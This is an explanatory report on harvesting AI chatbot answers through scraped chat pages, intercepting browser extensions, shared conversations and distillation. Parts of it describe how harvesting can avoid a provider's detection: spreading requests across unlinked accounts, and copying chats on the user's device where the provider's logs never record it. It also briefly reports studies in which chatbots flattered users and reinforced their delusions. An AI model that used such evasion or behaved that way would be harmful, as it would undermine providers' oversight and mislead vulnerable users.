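# Scraping AI Model Outputs from Human-Readable Interfaces

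## What does it mean to scrape a language model?

Data scraping is the automated extraction of data from output that a program produces for people to read. A language model is an AI system that generates text in reply to a typed request, called a prompt, and most people use one through a chat product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Scraping a language model means collecting its displayed answers in bulk, usually with a program. Researchers do this to audit the products. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put test questions to all three chat sites and graded the answers. Companies also collect answers, by scraping and other means, to train their own models. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, accuses three Chinese competitors of this in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In this report, the provider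 is the company that runs a model and serves its answers, and a harvester is anyone who collects those answers in bulk, with or without permission.

Scraping differs from ordinary data processing because it extracts data from output meant for people to read. Programs normally exchange data in formats designed for the purpose, with fixed fields and documented rules, and taking such data apart is called parsing. For example, a weather service might send other programs a field labelled "temperature" holding the number 14, while its web page shows a cloud icon, an advertisement and the words "14° and breezy". A scraper has to find the number among the other content on the page, and there is no guarantee that it will stay in the same place.

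Some policy writing uses the word more loosely. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright reports that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, proposes a working definition that covers any automated extraction of information from third-party websites. That definition suits the OECD's *Intellectual property issues in artificial intelligence trained on scraped data*, which deals with scraping as a primary source of the text developers use to train language models. The older definition works better for the models' answers, because many answers appear in phone apps and never on a website.

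### From terminal screens to web pages

The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, dates the term *screen scraping* to around 1980, when it referred to tricks like reading a terminal's display memory through a spare port. The terminal showed text from a larger computer, which often had no other way to pass on its data. The glossary calls the technique ugly and a last resort, very likely to break when the display format changes even slightly.

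Banks had a commercial reason to tolerate that. The news agency Reuters also sold market prices, and from 1973 it distributed many of them through a system named Monitor. According to The Baron's *Reuters technical development chronology 1970-1974*, on a website about the company's history, a Monitor page was a table of 12 rows of 64 characters. Each page belonged to a contributor, who decided which customers could view it. A dealer could read the page at a glance, but a trading program could not use the figures in calculations until somebody retyped them.

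Boilen's *Method for dynamically creating a receiver definable local trading instrument displayable record*, a patent that Reuters filed in May 1986, describes how to avoid the typing. The customer creates a template for a page, which marks out areas within a row and defines each field by its distance from the start of the area and its length. For example, the template might record that a bid price begins twelve characters in and runs for six. The customer's computer then extracts those six characters from every update and treats them as a number. If the contributor shifts the column by one place, the computer extracts the wrong characters, which is the fragility criticized in the Jargon File.

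Customers were meanwhile building their own tools. WatersTechnology's *Page Shredder To Feed Analytics On Shearson Fixed-Income Desk* reported that the investment bank Shearson Lehman Hutton found vendors could not meet its need for price data, so it wrote a "page shredder" to supply its bond traders' software. The vendors responded by selling the structured data themselves. In 1987 Reuters introduced the Logiciser, which turned Monitor pages into individually coded items on a newer network, according to The Baron's *Reuters technical development chronology 1985-1989*. WatersTechnology's *Rich Page Parser Will Enhance Triarch Toolkit* reported that a Reuters subsidiary planned a page parser for early 1989 to head off customers who had started parsing pages themselves. Reuters' competitor Telerate prepared a feed that its customers could use without shredding pages, according to WatersTechnology's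 *Telerate Prepares Record- And Page-Based TDPF-Successor As Part Of Stragic Overhaul*.

Web scraping applies the same method to HTML, the markup language of web pages. A program fetches a page, searches the markup for a pattern that surrounds the wanted item, and stores that item. Here too, some operators eventually opened a structured channel. In 2000, Salesforce and eBay each launched an application programming interface (API), a documented way for programs to send requests and receive data.

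Language model providers already sell access through APIs, so people who scrape the models mostly cannot justify it by saying that no other source exists. They have other reasons. Wang and colleagues used the chat pages because they wanted to measure what users actually see, and an API bypasses much of the product. Some potential customers cannot buy access, since Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China. Others want to save money. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from three US security agencies, describes companies that do so by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

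Website operators have traditionally made three complaints about scrapers. First, a program can request pages far faster than a person, which puts load on servers the operator pays for. The shopping channel QVC alleged in a 2014 lawsuit that a shopping app's crawler sent its site up to 36,000 requests a minute and took it down for two days. Second, the operator loses revenue, because a program doesn't look at advertisements and may copy the content to a competing site. Third, the operator can't correct or withdraw a copy held elsewhere, or decide who sees it.

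### How an answer reaches the screen

Unlike a Monitor page, a chat answer does not exist until somebody asks for it, so anyone who wants to scrape new answers has to supply the prompts as well as copy the results.

When a user enters a prompt, the chat page sends it to the provider's servers. The model rarely receives the prompt alone. Wang and colleagues divide the path into nine layers, several of which are involved before any text appears. The servers check the account and its subscription tier, choose a version of the model, and add the provider's hidden instructions and any earlier conversation. The product may also run a web search or another tool and pass the results to the model.

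The model then generates its answer one small unit, called a token, at a time. OpenAI's developer guide to streaming gives an example in which the joke "Why don't scientists trust atoms? Because they make up everything!" arrives in twelve pieces, beginning with "Why" and " don't" (including the leading space). A program that uses the API can wait for the complete text or receive the pieces as they are generated. Chat pages generally do the latter, which is why the answer appears as if it were being typed. In Deno's short programming tutorial, *Stream an OpenAI response to the browser*, the server forwards each piece as a separate message, and a few lines of code in the browser add it to the page.

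OpenAI warns developers that streaming makes answers harder to moderate because they arrive in parts. Its own moderation scores arrive only after the model has finished, when a streamed answer is already on the reader's screen.

The last step is rendering. The model marks headings and bold type with plain symbols, called Markdown, and the page converts these into formatted text and adds citations, buttons and menus. The page may also show text that the API does not return. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a comparison of answers to health questions, found that every GPT-5.4 answer on ChatGPT's page began with a short preamble about the model's intended approach, while the API responses had none. A harvester therefore collects the output of the whole product, and anyone who wants only the model's words has to remove the rest, as Wang and colleagues did before grading.

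Chat sites and their phone and desktop apps are the obvious places to find model answers displayed. Wang and colleagues cite a figure of more than 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. Search engines also show AI-written answers above their links, and companies put chatbots on their customer-service pages. Chat products let users turn conversations into public links, and people paste conversations into forums and social media. Anyone who finds these shared conversations can copy them without prompting a model, much like text on an ordinary web page.

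### The vocabulary of harvesting

Providers measure text length in tokens and charge by the token. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one token at about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rare words tend to split into several. For example, Cook's *The difference between tokens and words* (2025) shows that " trumpet" is one token, while " flugelhorn" splits into " fl", "ug", "el" and "horn".

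An exchange is one prompt and the answer to it, such as a request for a joke and the joke the model returns. An exchange can contain a dozen tokens or many thousands, so the number of exchanges is not a good measure of the amount of text. The advisory by NSA, CISA and FBI uses both units, describing billions of tokens across millions of exchanges.

A program can send the same kind of prompt through an API instead of a web page. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the program sends a model's name and a prompt asking it to say "double bubble bath" ten times fast. The reply comes back as labelled data, including the input and output token counts used for billing. Collecting answers this way is not scraping under the strict definition, because the provider built the API for programs to use. Disputes over copying seldom make this distinction. Anthropic says the traffic it objected to ran through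 its API and through cloud platforms that resell Claude, and the US agencies list APIs and shared subscriptions together.

A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that many models generate before the final answer. A model asked to multiply 17 by 24 might first write that 17 times 20 is 340, that 17 times 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408. The user may see only "408", or a summary of the steps. OpenAI does not show reasoning tokens as answer text but bills for them as output. If a model uses 2,000 tokens on reasoning and 400 on its answer, an API customer pays for 2,400 tokens and reads an answer of about 300 words. A scraped page contains only what the provider chose to display, which may not include the full trace.

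Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A company might put 100,000 customer questions to its large model and train a small one on the questions and answers, so that the small model handles similar questions at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic calls the method widely used and legitimate, and notes that leading developers routinely distil their own models. It becomes contested when the teacher belongs to someone else who forbids it. The training procedure is the same either way, which is one reason arguments over particular cases depend so heavily on accounts, contracts and intent.

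Model extraction is the goal of building a substitute for a model from its answers alone, without access to its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and distillation is the technique. Suppose a firm charges for a model that labels product reviews as positive or negative. A customer sends it 50,000 reviews, trains a new model on the labels, and finds that the two models agree on almost every new review, so the customer no longer needs the firm. A general-purpose chat model is far harder to replace, and a harvester may settle for copying one of its skills, such as writing code.

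### What "unmonitored" can mean

The collection of a model's answers is "unmonitored" in one sense if the provider never sees it happen. If a user posts a conversation on a forum and a harvester copies it from there, the provider's records contain only an ordinary exchange with a customer, so analyzing them cannot reveal the copying.

"Scraping" can also describe requests that the provider sees in full but cannot tell from ordinary use. Anthropic gives an example of the kind of prompt it found in the disputed traffic, which tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete and transparent reasoning. Many real analysts might send the same prompt. Anthropic could see a pattern only because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Someone who scrapes with far fewer requests, or from accounts the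 provider cannot link, may leave no such pattern.

Alternatively, the provider could detect harvesting but does not look for it. The evidence is in its logs, but nobody has analyzed them, perhaps because doing so is expensive or because false alarms would affect paying customers. An outsider will struggle to distinguish this from a failure of detection, since a harvester whose accounts stay open does not know whether a detector missed them or never ran. Public statements help only a little. For example, Anthropic describes its classifiers, the programs that sort suspect traffic from normal traffic, as tools for API traffic, and does not say whether they also cover its chat pages. Better detection helps when harvesting blends in with ordinary use, but it does not help if the provider has not decided to look.

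Harvesters collect displayed answers in three ways. They can run automated sessions, in which a program takes the place of a person on the chat page, entering prompts and saving the replies. They can intercept exchanges on a user's device with software, such as a browser extension, that copies a real person's conversations with a model. They can also gather conversations that users have already made public.

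## How are answers collected from a chat page, and how do they differ from what an API returns?

In an automated session, a program operates the browser instead of a person. Wang and colleagues tested three chat sites this way. A researcher logged in by hand, and the program then checked that the page's text box was ready. For each test question, it opened a new conversation so that earlier questions could not influence the answer, selected the model again, and entered the prompt.

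Because the answer appears piece by piece, the program also has to detect when it is complete. Wang and colleagues' version checked the page twice a second and waited for two separate signs that generation had ended. It then saved the whole page, and a different program extracted the answer later, so the researchers could correct extraction mistakes without asking the question again.

If a user asks which phone has the best camera, the page might show three paragraphs of advice, links to reviews, and a row of product cards with pictures and prices, all surrounded by menus and buttons. The extracting program finds each part by the markup around it, and what it keeps depends on the purpose. Wang and colleagues kept only the text they had to grade. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) studied shopping advice in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, so they kept the source links and product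 displays. They also saved the data the site sent to the browser, which included the full addresses of Gemini's citations.

### Where a session breaks

Scraping depends on a page that the provider can redesign at any time. Conductor's *Scraping vs. API* lists changed layouts, log-in procedures, bot checks and request limits as the usual causes of failure. Conductor sells monitoring through APIs, so it has a reason to make scraping sound bad. But seoClarity, a marketing-software company that scrapes chat pages, concedes that the method takes more technical effort.

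Wang and colleagues planned for several of these failures. If no answer appeared within 90 seconds, their program refreshed the page, and after ten minutes without a complete answer it started again in a new conversation. If the site blocked the automation, that session ended. One site turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, which would have changed the test. The researchers sent at most 150 prompts in any three hours and paused for two hours whenever they hit a site's own limit. They needed about 51,000 answers from chat pages, and the whole collection ran from early March to late May 2026.

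A scraper can keep working after a page starts to display something different, which is harder to notice than a scraper that returns nothing. Searchable, a company that tracks brands in AI answers, ran into this problem when it studied changes in ChatGPT's web searches and source lists. It read both from a panel that shows ChatGPT's research. If OpenAI had begun to display more of an existing process, Searchable would have recorded the same change. A second scraper agreed with the first, which ruled out a bug in one of them, but it couldn't rule out a change in the display because both read the same panel.

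### The trade in displayed answers

Searchable belongs to an industry that scrapes openly. Companies want to know whether ChatGPT recommends them when someone asks for a running shoe or a bank account. The providers do not publish rankings (Yesilyurt, 2026, *How AI Visibility Tools Actually Collect Data*), so tracking firms run the prompts themselves and sell the results as "AI visibility". One of these firms, Profound, raised $180 million in September 2026 at a valuation of $1.8 billion, nearly double its February valuation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Profound raised $180m at a $1.8bn valuation to sell brands visibility*).

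Firms collect answers in large volumes and by different methods. Ahrefs' *86% of Top Mentioned Sources Are Not Shared Across ChatGPT, Perplexity* covers 957,000 ChatGPT prompts from June 2025 alone. Searchable gets only about 2% of its ChatGPT volume through an API and scrapes the rest.

A tracking firm can buy a ready-made scraper instead of building its own. In August 2025, the web-scraping company Oxylabs began selling scrapers for ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity (an AI search engine) and Google's AI Mode. Its announcement, *New Dedicated Scrapers for AI-Generated Results* (Matusevičiūtė, 2025), suggests using them to monitor brands and to collect answers for training or fine-tuning AI models.

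Firms disagree about how to collect answers, and each tends to recommend what it sells. Conductor argues that most trackers scrape logged-out sessions, where providers often serve older or weaker models, so the results misrepresent what most users see, because most users log in. Some evidence supports this. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues opened Gemini without logging in, the default model was gemini-3.5-flash-lite, a lightweight model judging by its name. But scrapers can also use logged-in sessions, as seoClarity does, so the objection applies only to logged-out scraping.

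### How different are the answers?

The case for scraping rests on comparisons run by scraping firms. The largest comes from Surfer, which sells tracking based on scraped pages. *Why You Cannot Track AI Visibility Through an API* (Kaleta, 2026) reports that Surfer put 1,000 prompts to five AI products in August 2026, through both the page and an API, and collected 13,779 answers. ChatGPT's API answers had 2.05 times as many words as its page answers and mentioned more brands (13.8 against 7.9), but cited fewer sources (3.1 against 12.1). Perplexity cited more sources through the API (19.5) than on the page (about 10). An earlier run covering only ChatGPT and Perplexity also found differences in length, brands and sources, but Surfer's page now gives figures only for the 2026 run.

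Surfer mainly measures overlap, the number of items two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. If the page recommends Apple, Samsung and Google, and the API recommends Apple, Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo, the lists share two of five brands, an overlap of 40%. After merging different spellings of the same name, Surfer found brand overlaps between 21.3% and 31.6%. Kaleta concludes that tracking through an API is unreliable.

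Surfer asked each question only once per method. Models choose their words partly at random, so two answers from the same page also differ, and a low overlap between page and API is hard to interpret without knowing how much repeated answers from the page overlap. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues measured both kinds of overlap. They submitted 117 real shopping questions three times to each system, and sent each question to the API within a fraction of a second of capturing the page's answer. The table gives the average overlap between the website domains shown as sources.

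| Comparison | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Page against the same page | 26.0% | 29.8% |
| API against the same API | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Page against API | 12.0% | 14.8% |

The difference between page and API is real, since their overlap is about half of what the page has with itself. But the page's sources already change a good deal when somebody simply repeats the question. If two answers show the same number of domains, an overlap of 26% means that about four in ten of the domains in one also appear in the other. The products change too. Between two ChatGPT page answers to the same question, the average overlap in recommended products was only 17.8%, though this understates the agreement because "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" counted as different products. Some of Surfer's missing brands would presumably have gone missing in a second scrape as well, and Kaleta admits that randomness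 accounts for part of the disagreement. Yesilyurt recommends running each prompt several times a day for this reason. (Yesilyurt also recommends the tracking firm Peec AI, for which he writes.)

For *Zero query overlaps between GPT-5.2 (API) and ChatGPT.com*, Genezio, another tracking firm, ran 3,645 conversations about British banks over 27 days and recorded the web searches that the page and the API generated. The two had none of the 3,856 distinct searches in common. But Genezio counted only exact matches, and the page's searches were long phrases that it rarely repeated (1.12 uses each on average), so the sources are better evidence of a difference. Only 704 of 5,701 web addresses, or 12.3%, appeared in both. Banks' own sites made up 36.0% of the API's source uses and 6.1% of the page's, while the page relied more on comparison sites.

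An academic study of different products, by researchers with no tracking service to sell, supports that last finding. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT's API cited manufacturers such as Nvidia and Asus more often than the chat page did, while the page cited more technology publishers. A company that relied on the API could therefore overestimate how much its own website matters to ChatGPT's users.

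The page and the API can also differ in accuracy. Wang and colleagues gave seven systems identical questions from nine benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), with web search and other tools turned off where possible. Every system had a higher average score through the API, and the overall gap was 3.4 percentage points. Some individual gaps were much larger, with GPT-5.4 Thinking scoring 94.0% on a pronoun-resolution test through the API and 75.0% on the page. The page did better in a few cases, and *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance* (2024) describes developers who generally found that the web version outperformed the API.

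Studies of behaviour also disagree on the direction of the difference. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had a model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 56 long conversations with ChatGPT. They used API versions that OpenAI says reflect the chat page. With the older model, GPT-4o, the API showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour as the page, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and the page referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, the page was slightly worse. The sample is small, but the 40-fold difference with GPT-4o is hard to dismiss. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave personality questionnaires to seven models and found the API versions less hostile than the chat page versions.

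### Why the same prompt gets a different answer

One obvious possible cause is the system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that the chat product adds and an API request normally lacks. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding publicly circulated versions of these prompts to their API requests. The API's answers became about as inconsistent from run to run as the page's, but the accuracy gap hardly changed. In one case the gap grew sharply. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.3% on the page in a sentence-completion test, and adding the prompt lowered its API score from 88.3% to 63.0%. The circulated prompts may be incomplete or out of date, so the real ones could still explain the accuracy gap, but the results show that an outsider can't reliably reproduce the page's answers by adding a leaked prompt to an API request.

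Web search explains much of the difference in sources. ChatGPT's page and its API search about equally often (on 88% and 83% of Surfer's prompts), but they search for different things, as the bank conversations show. In the shopping study, ChatGPT's API retrieved about 37 pages per question and cited about three, so a small difference in how pages are ranked could also produce a very different list of sources. Search can't explain Wang and colleagues' accuracy gap, however, because they turned it off for ChatGPT and Claude and told Gemini not to use it.

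Chat products can also remember earlier conversations and adapt to the user. The main academic comparisons excluded this by disabling memory or using temporary or logged-out sessions. Someone who has used ChatGPT for a year may therefore see answers that differ more from the API's than these studies measured.

Models can also change without notice. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5's API with another project's tests from August. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour about ten to one in August, but the ratio had reversed in October under the same model name. The chat page can also change while the API stays the same. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tracked the scores that chatbots returned in a test of how far they validate pseudo-science. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. Three months later, the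 API averaged 75.0, but thirteen of fifteen web runs returned zero.

The page and the API may sometimes run different models under one name. Wang and colleagues could not check this, and they call it a central limitation of their study. They did test the settings that the API exposes. Changing the randomness of the output made no significant difference to accuracy in any of eight tests, and changing the amount of reasoning made a difference in one of eight. The rest of the gap comes from something that only the provider can see.

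### What the page leaves out

A chat page gives its user much less control than an API. Many APIs let a customer set the temperature, which governs how often the model picks a less likely word. A researcher can lower it to make answers to the same question more repeatable, or raise it to make them more varied. On a chat page, the provider sets the temperature and does not disclose it.

Some APIs can also return the probabilities that the model gave to possible next words, but the page shows only the word it picked. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 95% and "Sydney" 3%. To estimate these probabilities from the page, a harvester would have to ask the same question many times and count the answers.

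A fixed model version is also harder to get from a chat page. Some API names include a date, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, whereas the page shows "GPT-5.4 Thinking" or no name at all. ChatGPT's logged-out page did not name its model, so Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked the chatbot, which replied that it was gpt-5.6-luna, but they could not verify this. API names without a date don't guarantee a fixed version either, as the reversal in GPT-5's behaviour shows.

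The API returns labelled data. ChatGPT's API lists the pages its search found separately from the pages it cited, and attaches each citation to a specific passage, while citations on the ChatGPT page refer to the whole answer. But APIs also omit some information. seoClarity notes that ChatGPT's shopping results and clickable product links appear only on the page. Kaleta could not compare the individual pages Gemini cited because Gemini's API returned temporary redirects instead of the real addresses.

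### Choosing between them

The chat page is a better source than the API for studying what the public sees. That makes it useful for brand tracking, and also for safety audits and consumer protection, where an API test could miss the behaviour that matters or find a problem that users never encounter. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which makes it subject to independent audits under EU law. An auditor who used only the API would be examining a different system from the one consumers use.

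The API is better for controlled experiments, because a researcher can change one setting at a time and repeat the test. Even Genezio, which recommends the page for tracking, recommends the API for this. The API is usually better for training data too, because someone training a student model wants a lot of clean text and has little use for product cards or the page's choice of sources. At Wang and colleagues' self-imposed pace of 150 prompts every three hours, someone collecting 100,000 answers would need 83 days of uninterrupted running and would still have to strip out the layout. The main reasons to collect training data from the page are that a subscription has a flat price or that the provider will not sell the person API access.

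## Can answers be collected without any unusual request reaching the provider?

A harvester can collect answers without sending any prompts by copying real users' conversations, either on users' devices as they chat or after they publish the conversations. An automated session, by contrast, sends the provider prompts that no customer needed answered, and enough of them may form a recognizable pattern.

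### Copying on the user's device

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to a browser, such as blocking advertisements. Many extensions have permission to read and change every page the user opens, including chat pages. In December 2025, the security company Koi reported that eight extensions with more than 8 million users in total were copying people's conversations with AI services. The eight extensions were four products, each listed in both the Chrome and Edge stores. Urban VPN Proxy, a free tool advertised as protecting privacy, was by far the largest. Koi says the extensions copied conversations from ten AI services but names only eight, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

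The copying began on 9 July 2025 with a new version of Urban VPN Proxy. Browsers install extension updates automatically, so people who had only wanted a VPN (which hides a user's location by routing traffic through another server) received the new code. The extension also advertised "AI protection", which warned users who were about to send a chatbot personal data such as an email address. According to Koi, the copying continued even with this feature off and the VPN disconnected.

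A chat page uses the browser's built-in functions to send prompts and fetch answers. When a user opened ChatGPT, for example, the Urban VPN extension inserted a script that replaced those functions with versions that did the same job but also copied the prompts and answers. The extension then sent the copies to Urban VPN's servers, along with the time and the name of the model.

If a user asks Claude to compare two mortgages, Anthropic receives one question from a real customer's account, typed at human speed, and returns one answer. The extension sends its copy directly from the user's computer to another company, so Anthropic's logs look the same as they would without the extension. A provider could add code to its page that checks for replaced functions, but an extension that can rewrite the page may be able to disable that code.

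This method yields cleaner text than scraping, because the script reads the answer before the browser lays it out among menus and buttons. But like scraping, it misses any reasoning trace that the provider doesn't send to the browser.

Other extensions scrape in the strict sense. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes two, with over 900,000 downloads. They found the parts of the ChatGPT or DeepSeek page containing the conversation, copied the messages and sent them out every 30 minutes. Both imitated a legitimate AI sidebar and asked permission to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data". OX Security reported them to Google on 29 December 2025, and they had left the store by late January, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026). Microsoft found activity from these extensions at more than 20,000 organisations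 and noted that the uploads resembled routine browser traffic, so an employer's security team could miss them too. Microsoft describes the stolen text as excerpts, whereas OX Security describes complete conversations. The difference would matter to anyone who wanted training data, because incomplete answers are poor examples.

The sources for these cases are mostly companies that sell protection against such extensions. Koi also faces a lawsuit over a different report, which allegedly contained findings hallucinated by AI (Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings* (2026)). But Urban VPN's published privacy policy supports Koi's main claim about the extension. It says that the company collects prompts and outputs and discloses prompts for "marketing analytics purposes". The dispute is mainly about whether users knew. A Californian user has sued the operator,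 Urban Cyber Security, which denies collecting conversations covertly. *Бесплатный VPN с двойным дном* (Antipov, 2026) points out that the number of installations is not the number of victims, and that the true scale remains unknown.

Removing individual extensions has not ended the practice. Rankiteo's *PromptSnatcher Ad Blocker Extensions Steal AI Chats From ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* describes two ad blockers with about 90,000 users that copied AI chats and recorded whether a user had a paid subscription. In July 2026, the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал reported in *Шпион в браузере* that an extension with about 100,000 users promised to improve users' prompts and copied chats from nine AI services.

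### Where the copied chats go

Urban VPN shares data with an affiliated data broker, BiScience, which turns it into commercial "insights" for business partners. Similarweb, which sells statistics about web traffic, collects chats more openly. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Similarweb's extension has about a million users and that its privacy policy now explicitly covers prompts, uploaded files and the answers to them. The likely customers are marketers, because intercepted chats contain people's real questions, which firms that track brands with automated sessions have to guess.

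No public evidence shows that anyone has trained a rival model on chats copied by browser extensions. The closest evidence concerns proxy resellers, which sell access to a model through accounts they control. Every prompt and answer passes through the reseller's servers, so the reseller can keep copies without installing anything on the customer's device. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* describes an investigation in which researcher Zilan Qian found that such services in China harvest prompts and outputs to resell as training data. In a passage quoted on the link blog skybrian-links, several Chinese developers say that the cheap access is a way to attract customers and that the real profit comes from the saved logs.

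Some AI companies may have bought these logs. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists buying users' transcripts from resellers among the labs' methods. The accusation comes from a competitor, and ClawBeat's account is a summary of a news article. If it is accurate, rival labs have obtained real users' conversations, but from resellers' servers rather than users' browsers. The provider also has more to investigate, because the resellers' accounts appear in its records.

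Some chat sites send parts of conversations to third parties through the advertising and analytics code on their pages. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 chat platforms and found that 21 leaked conversation titles to third-party trackers and nine leaked users' exact prompts. Titles and prompts are valuable to advertisers, but training a student model also requires the chatbot's answers.

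### Conversations that users publish

ShareGPT, a browser extension launched in December 2022, let users turn a ChatGPT conversation into a public web page with one click, at a time when ChatGPT had no sharing feature of its own. In an early use of these published answers, academics from Berkeley and other universities fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model on about 70,000 of the conversations in March 2023. They converted the pages back into Markdown, removed poor examples and named the result Vicuna. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost about $300. The conversations were copied from ShareGPT's website, so OpenAI had received only ordinary requests from ChatGPT users.

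That month, The Information reported that a Google engineer had objected to training Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, on ShareGPT conversations. Google denied using any.

OpenAI later added share links to ChatGPT. A link shows the conversation up to the moment the user creates it, and messages sent afterwards stay private (CPO Magazine). For a time in 2025, users could also tick a box that let search engines list the page. Some complained that the only apparent warning was in small grey type. Google indexed over 4,500 of these conversations, some highly personal, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI then withdrew the option, which it called a "short-lived experiment" (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*). A researcher had already scraped nearly 100,000 shared conversations, 404 Media reported, and OpenAI could not recall those copies.

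Weeks later, more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok turned up on Google as well, according to Forbes. Some conversations can be reached without a search engine. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) studied nine AI services in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* and found that several kept conversations at web addresses that anyone could open. Some services also passed these addresses to trackers, which could read the whole exchange.

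A share link usually leads to the provider's own website, so the provider can see when someone opens it. But opening the page does not run the model, and search engines routinely fetch such pages. Someone who downloaded 100,000 of them in an afternoon might stand out as any web scraper would, but someone who copied them from a forum or an existing archive would not.

Researchers have also built collections by offering people free chatbots. WildChat, published in 2024, contains about a million conversations from a public chatbot running on OpenAI's API. Its researchers asked visitors to agree that their conversations could be collected and released. LMSYS-Chat-1M, from the group behind Vicuna, contains another million conversations with 25 models. The group gathered them between April and August 2023 from its own demonstration site and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models. To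 OpenAI, a project like WildChat looks like any other customer running a chatbot, because the prompts come from real people with real questions. But this customer publishes the answers, and others can then download them without contacting OpenAI.

### Answers picked up by accident

People paste model answers into blogs, forums and product pages, often without labeling them as AI-generated. Developers train new models on crawls of the web, so they collect some of this text even if they don't intend to copy a competitor.

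A model that gets its own name wrong may have been trained on another model's answers collected from the web. In December 2023, Grok refused a request by citing OpenAI's policy. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's outputs and that the company had accidentally picked some up. A year later, users found that DeepSeek's V3 model often introduced itself as ChatGPT. DeepSeek has since said it did not deliberately add model-written text to V3's main training data, but that some web pages it crawled contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

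When a model calls itself by a competitor's name, that is weak evidence of how the name got into its training data. The mistake could also come from deliberate distillation or from human-written articles about chatbots, where "ChatGPT" is the name that most often follows "I asked". A correct name is also weak evidence, because a developer can delete every mention of a competitor before training.

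### How these routes compare with automated sessions

Copying real conversations can produce far more text than running automated sessions. At Wang and colleagues' pace, automated sessions yield at most 1,200 exchanges a day. If 1% of the 8 million installations Koi counted belonged to someone who asked a chatbot one question a day, the extensions would collect 80,000 exchanges a day. A harvester could run many sessions in parallel to catch up, but each extra account costs money and gives the provider another chance to notice. Published conversations are a smaller and less regular source. They appear when people choose to share them, and a provider can cut them off by changing one feature, as OpenAI did.

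The main drawback of harvesting existing chats is that the collector can't choose the prompts. Someone who wants a student model to write better database code can use an automated session to ask for 10,000 database programs of increasing difficulty. The same person searching intercepted chats would have to pick out the relevant exchanges from recipes, homework and relationship advice, and might find few hard problems. Published chats are also biased, because people tend to share answers that are funny, impressive or badly wrong. Old collections have the further problem that they reflect what older models could do. Most of the ChatGPT answers used to train Vicuna came from models far weaker than today's.

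Automated sessions do the least harm to privacy, because the harvester writes the prompts and need not include anyone else's private information. Interception does the most harm, because it can capture medical questions, unreleased code and business plans from people who never meant to share them. The extensions that OX Security examined also attached an identifier to each user. Publication involves some choice, but people may not understand what they are agreeing to, and removing names afterwards is difficult. WildChat's creators tried to remove personal details before releasing it, but *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah et al., 2024) found personally identifying information in 48% of the translation requests it examined and 16% of the code-editing requests. People had pasted in whole emails and documents to work on.

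A company that trained on intercepted chats would risk producing a model that repeats people's private details, and would have trouble explaining where the data came from. Ordinary web crawls carry less privacy risk, but they usually capture an answer without its prompt, so they are less useful for teaching a model to follow instructions.

Real conversations have an advantage over invented prompts because they show what people ask, how they follow up and when they complain that an answer is wrong, which helps in training a chatbot for the public. WildChat describes using its collection to fine-tune a version of Llama 2, Meta's successor to LLaMA. A harvester can also keep only the prompts and send them to a newer model for up-to-date answers, but those requests give the provider another chance to detect the harvesting.

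## How much has been harvested, by whom and by which route?

The largest published count comes from Anthropic, which says three Chinese companies harvested more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The total across all providers is probably higher, but outsiders can't calculate it. Almost every figure comes from a provider or a US agency accusing a Chinese developer, and none separates harvesting through chat pages from harvesting through APIs.

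### The campaigns made public in 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House of Representatives committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of training on American models' outputs. As its main evidence, quoted in The News, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that masked their source, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect US models' outputs for distillation. OpenAI also said that Chinese model developers and university laboratories were using its models in ways that would help them build competitors, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Press accounts of the memo give no count of exchanges.

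Google said that month that a single campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. It described those responsible only as companies and researchers looking for a competitive advantage.

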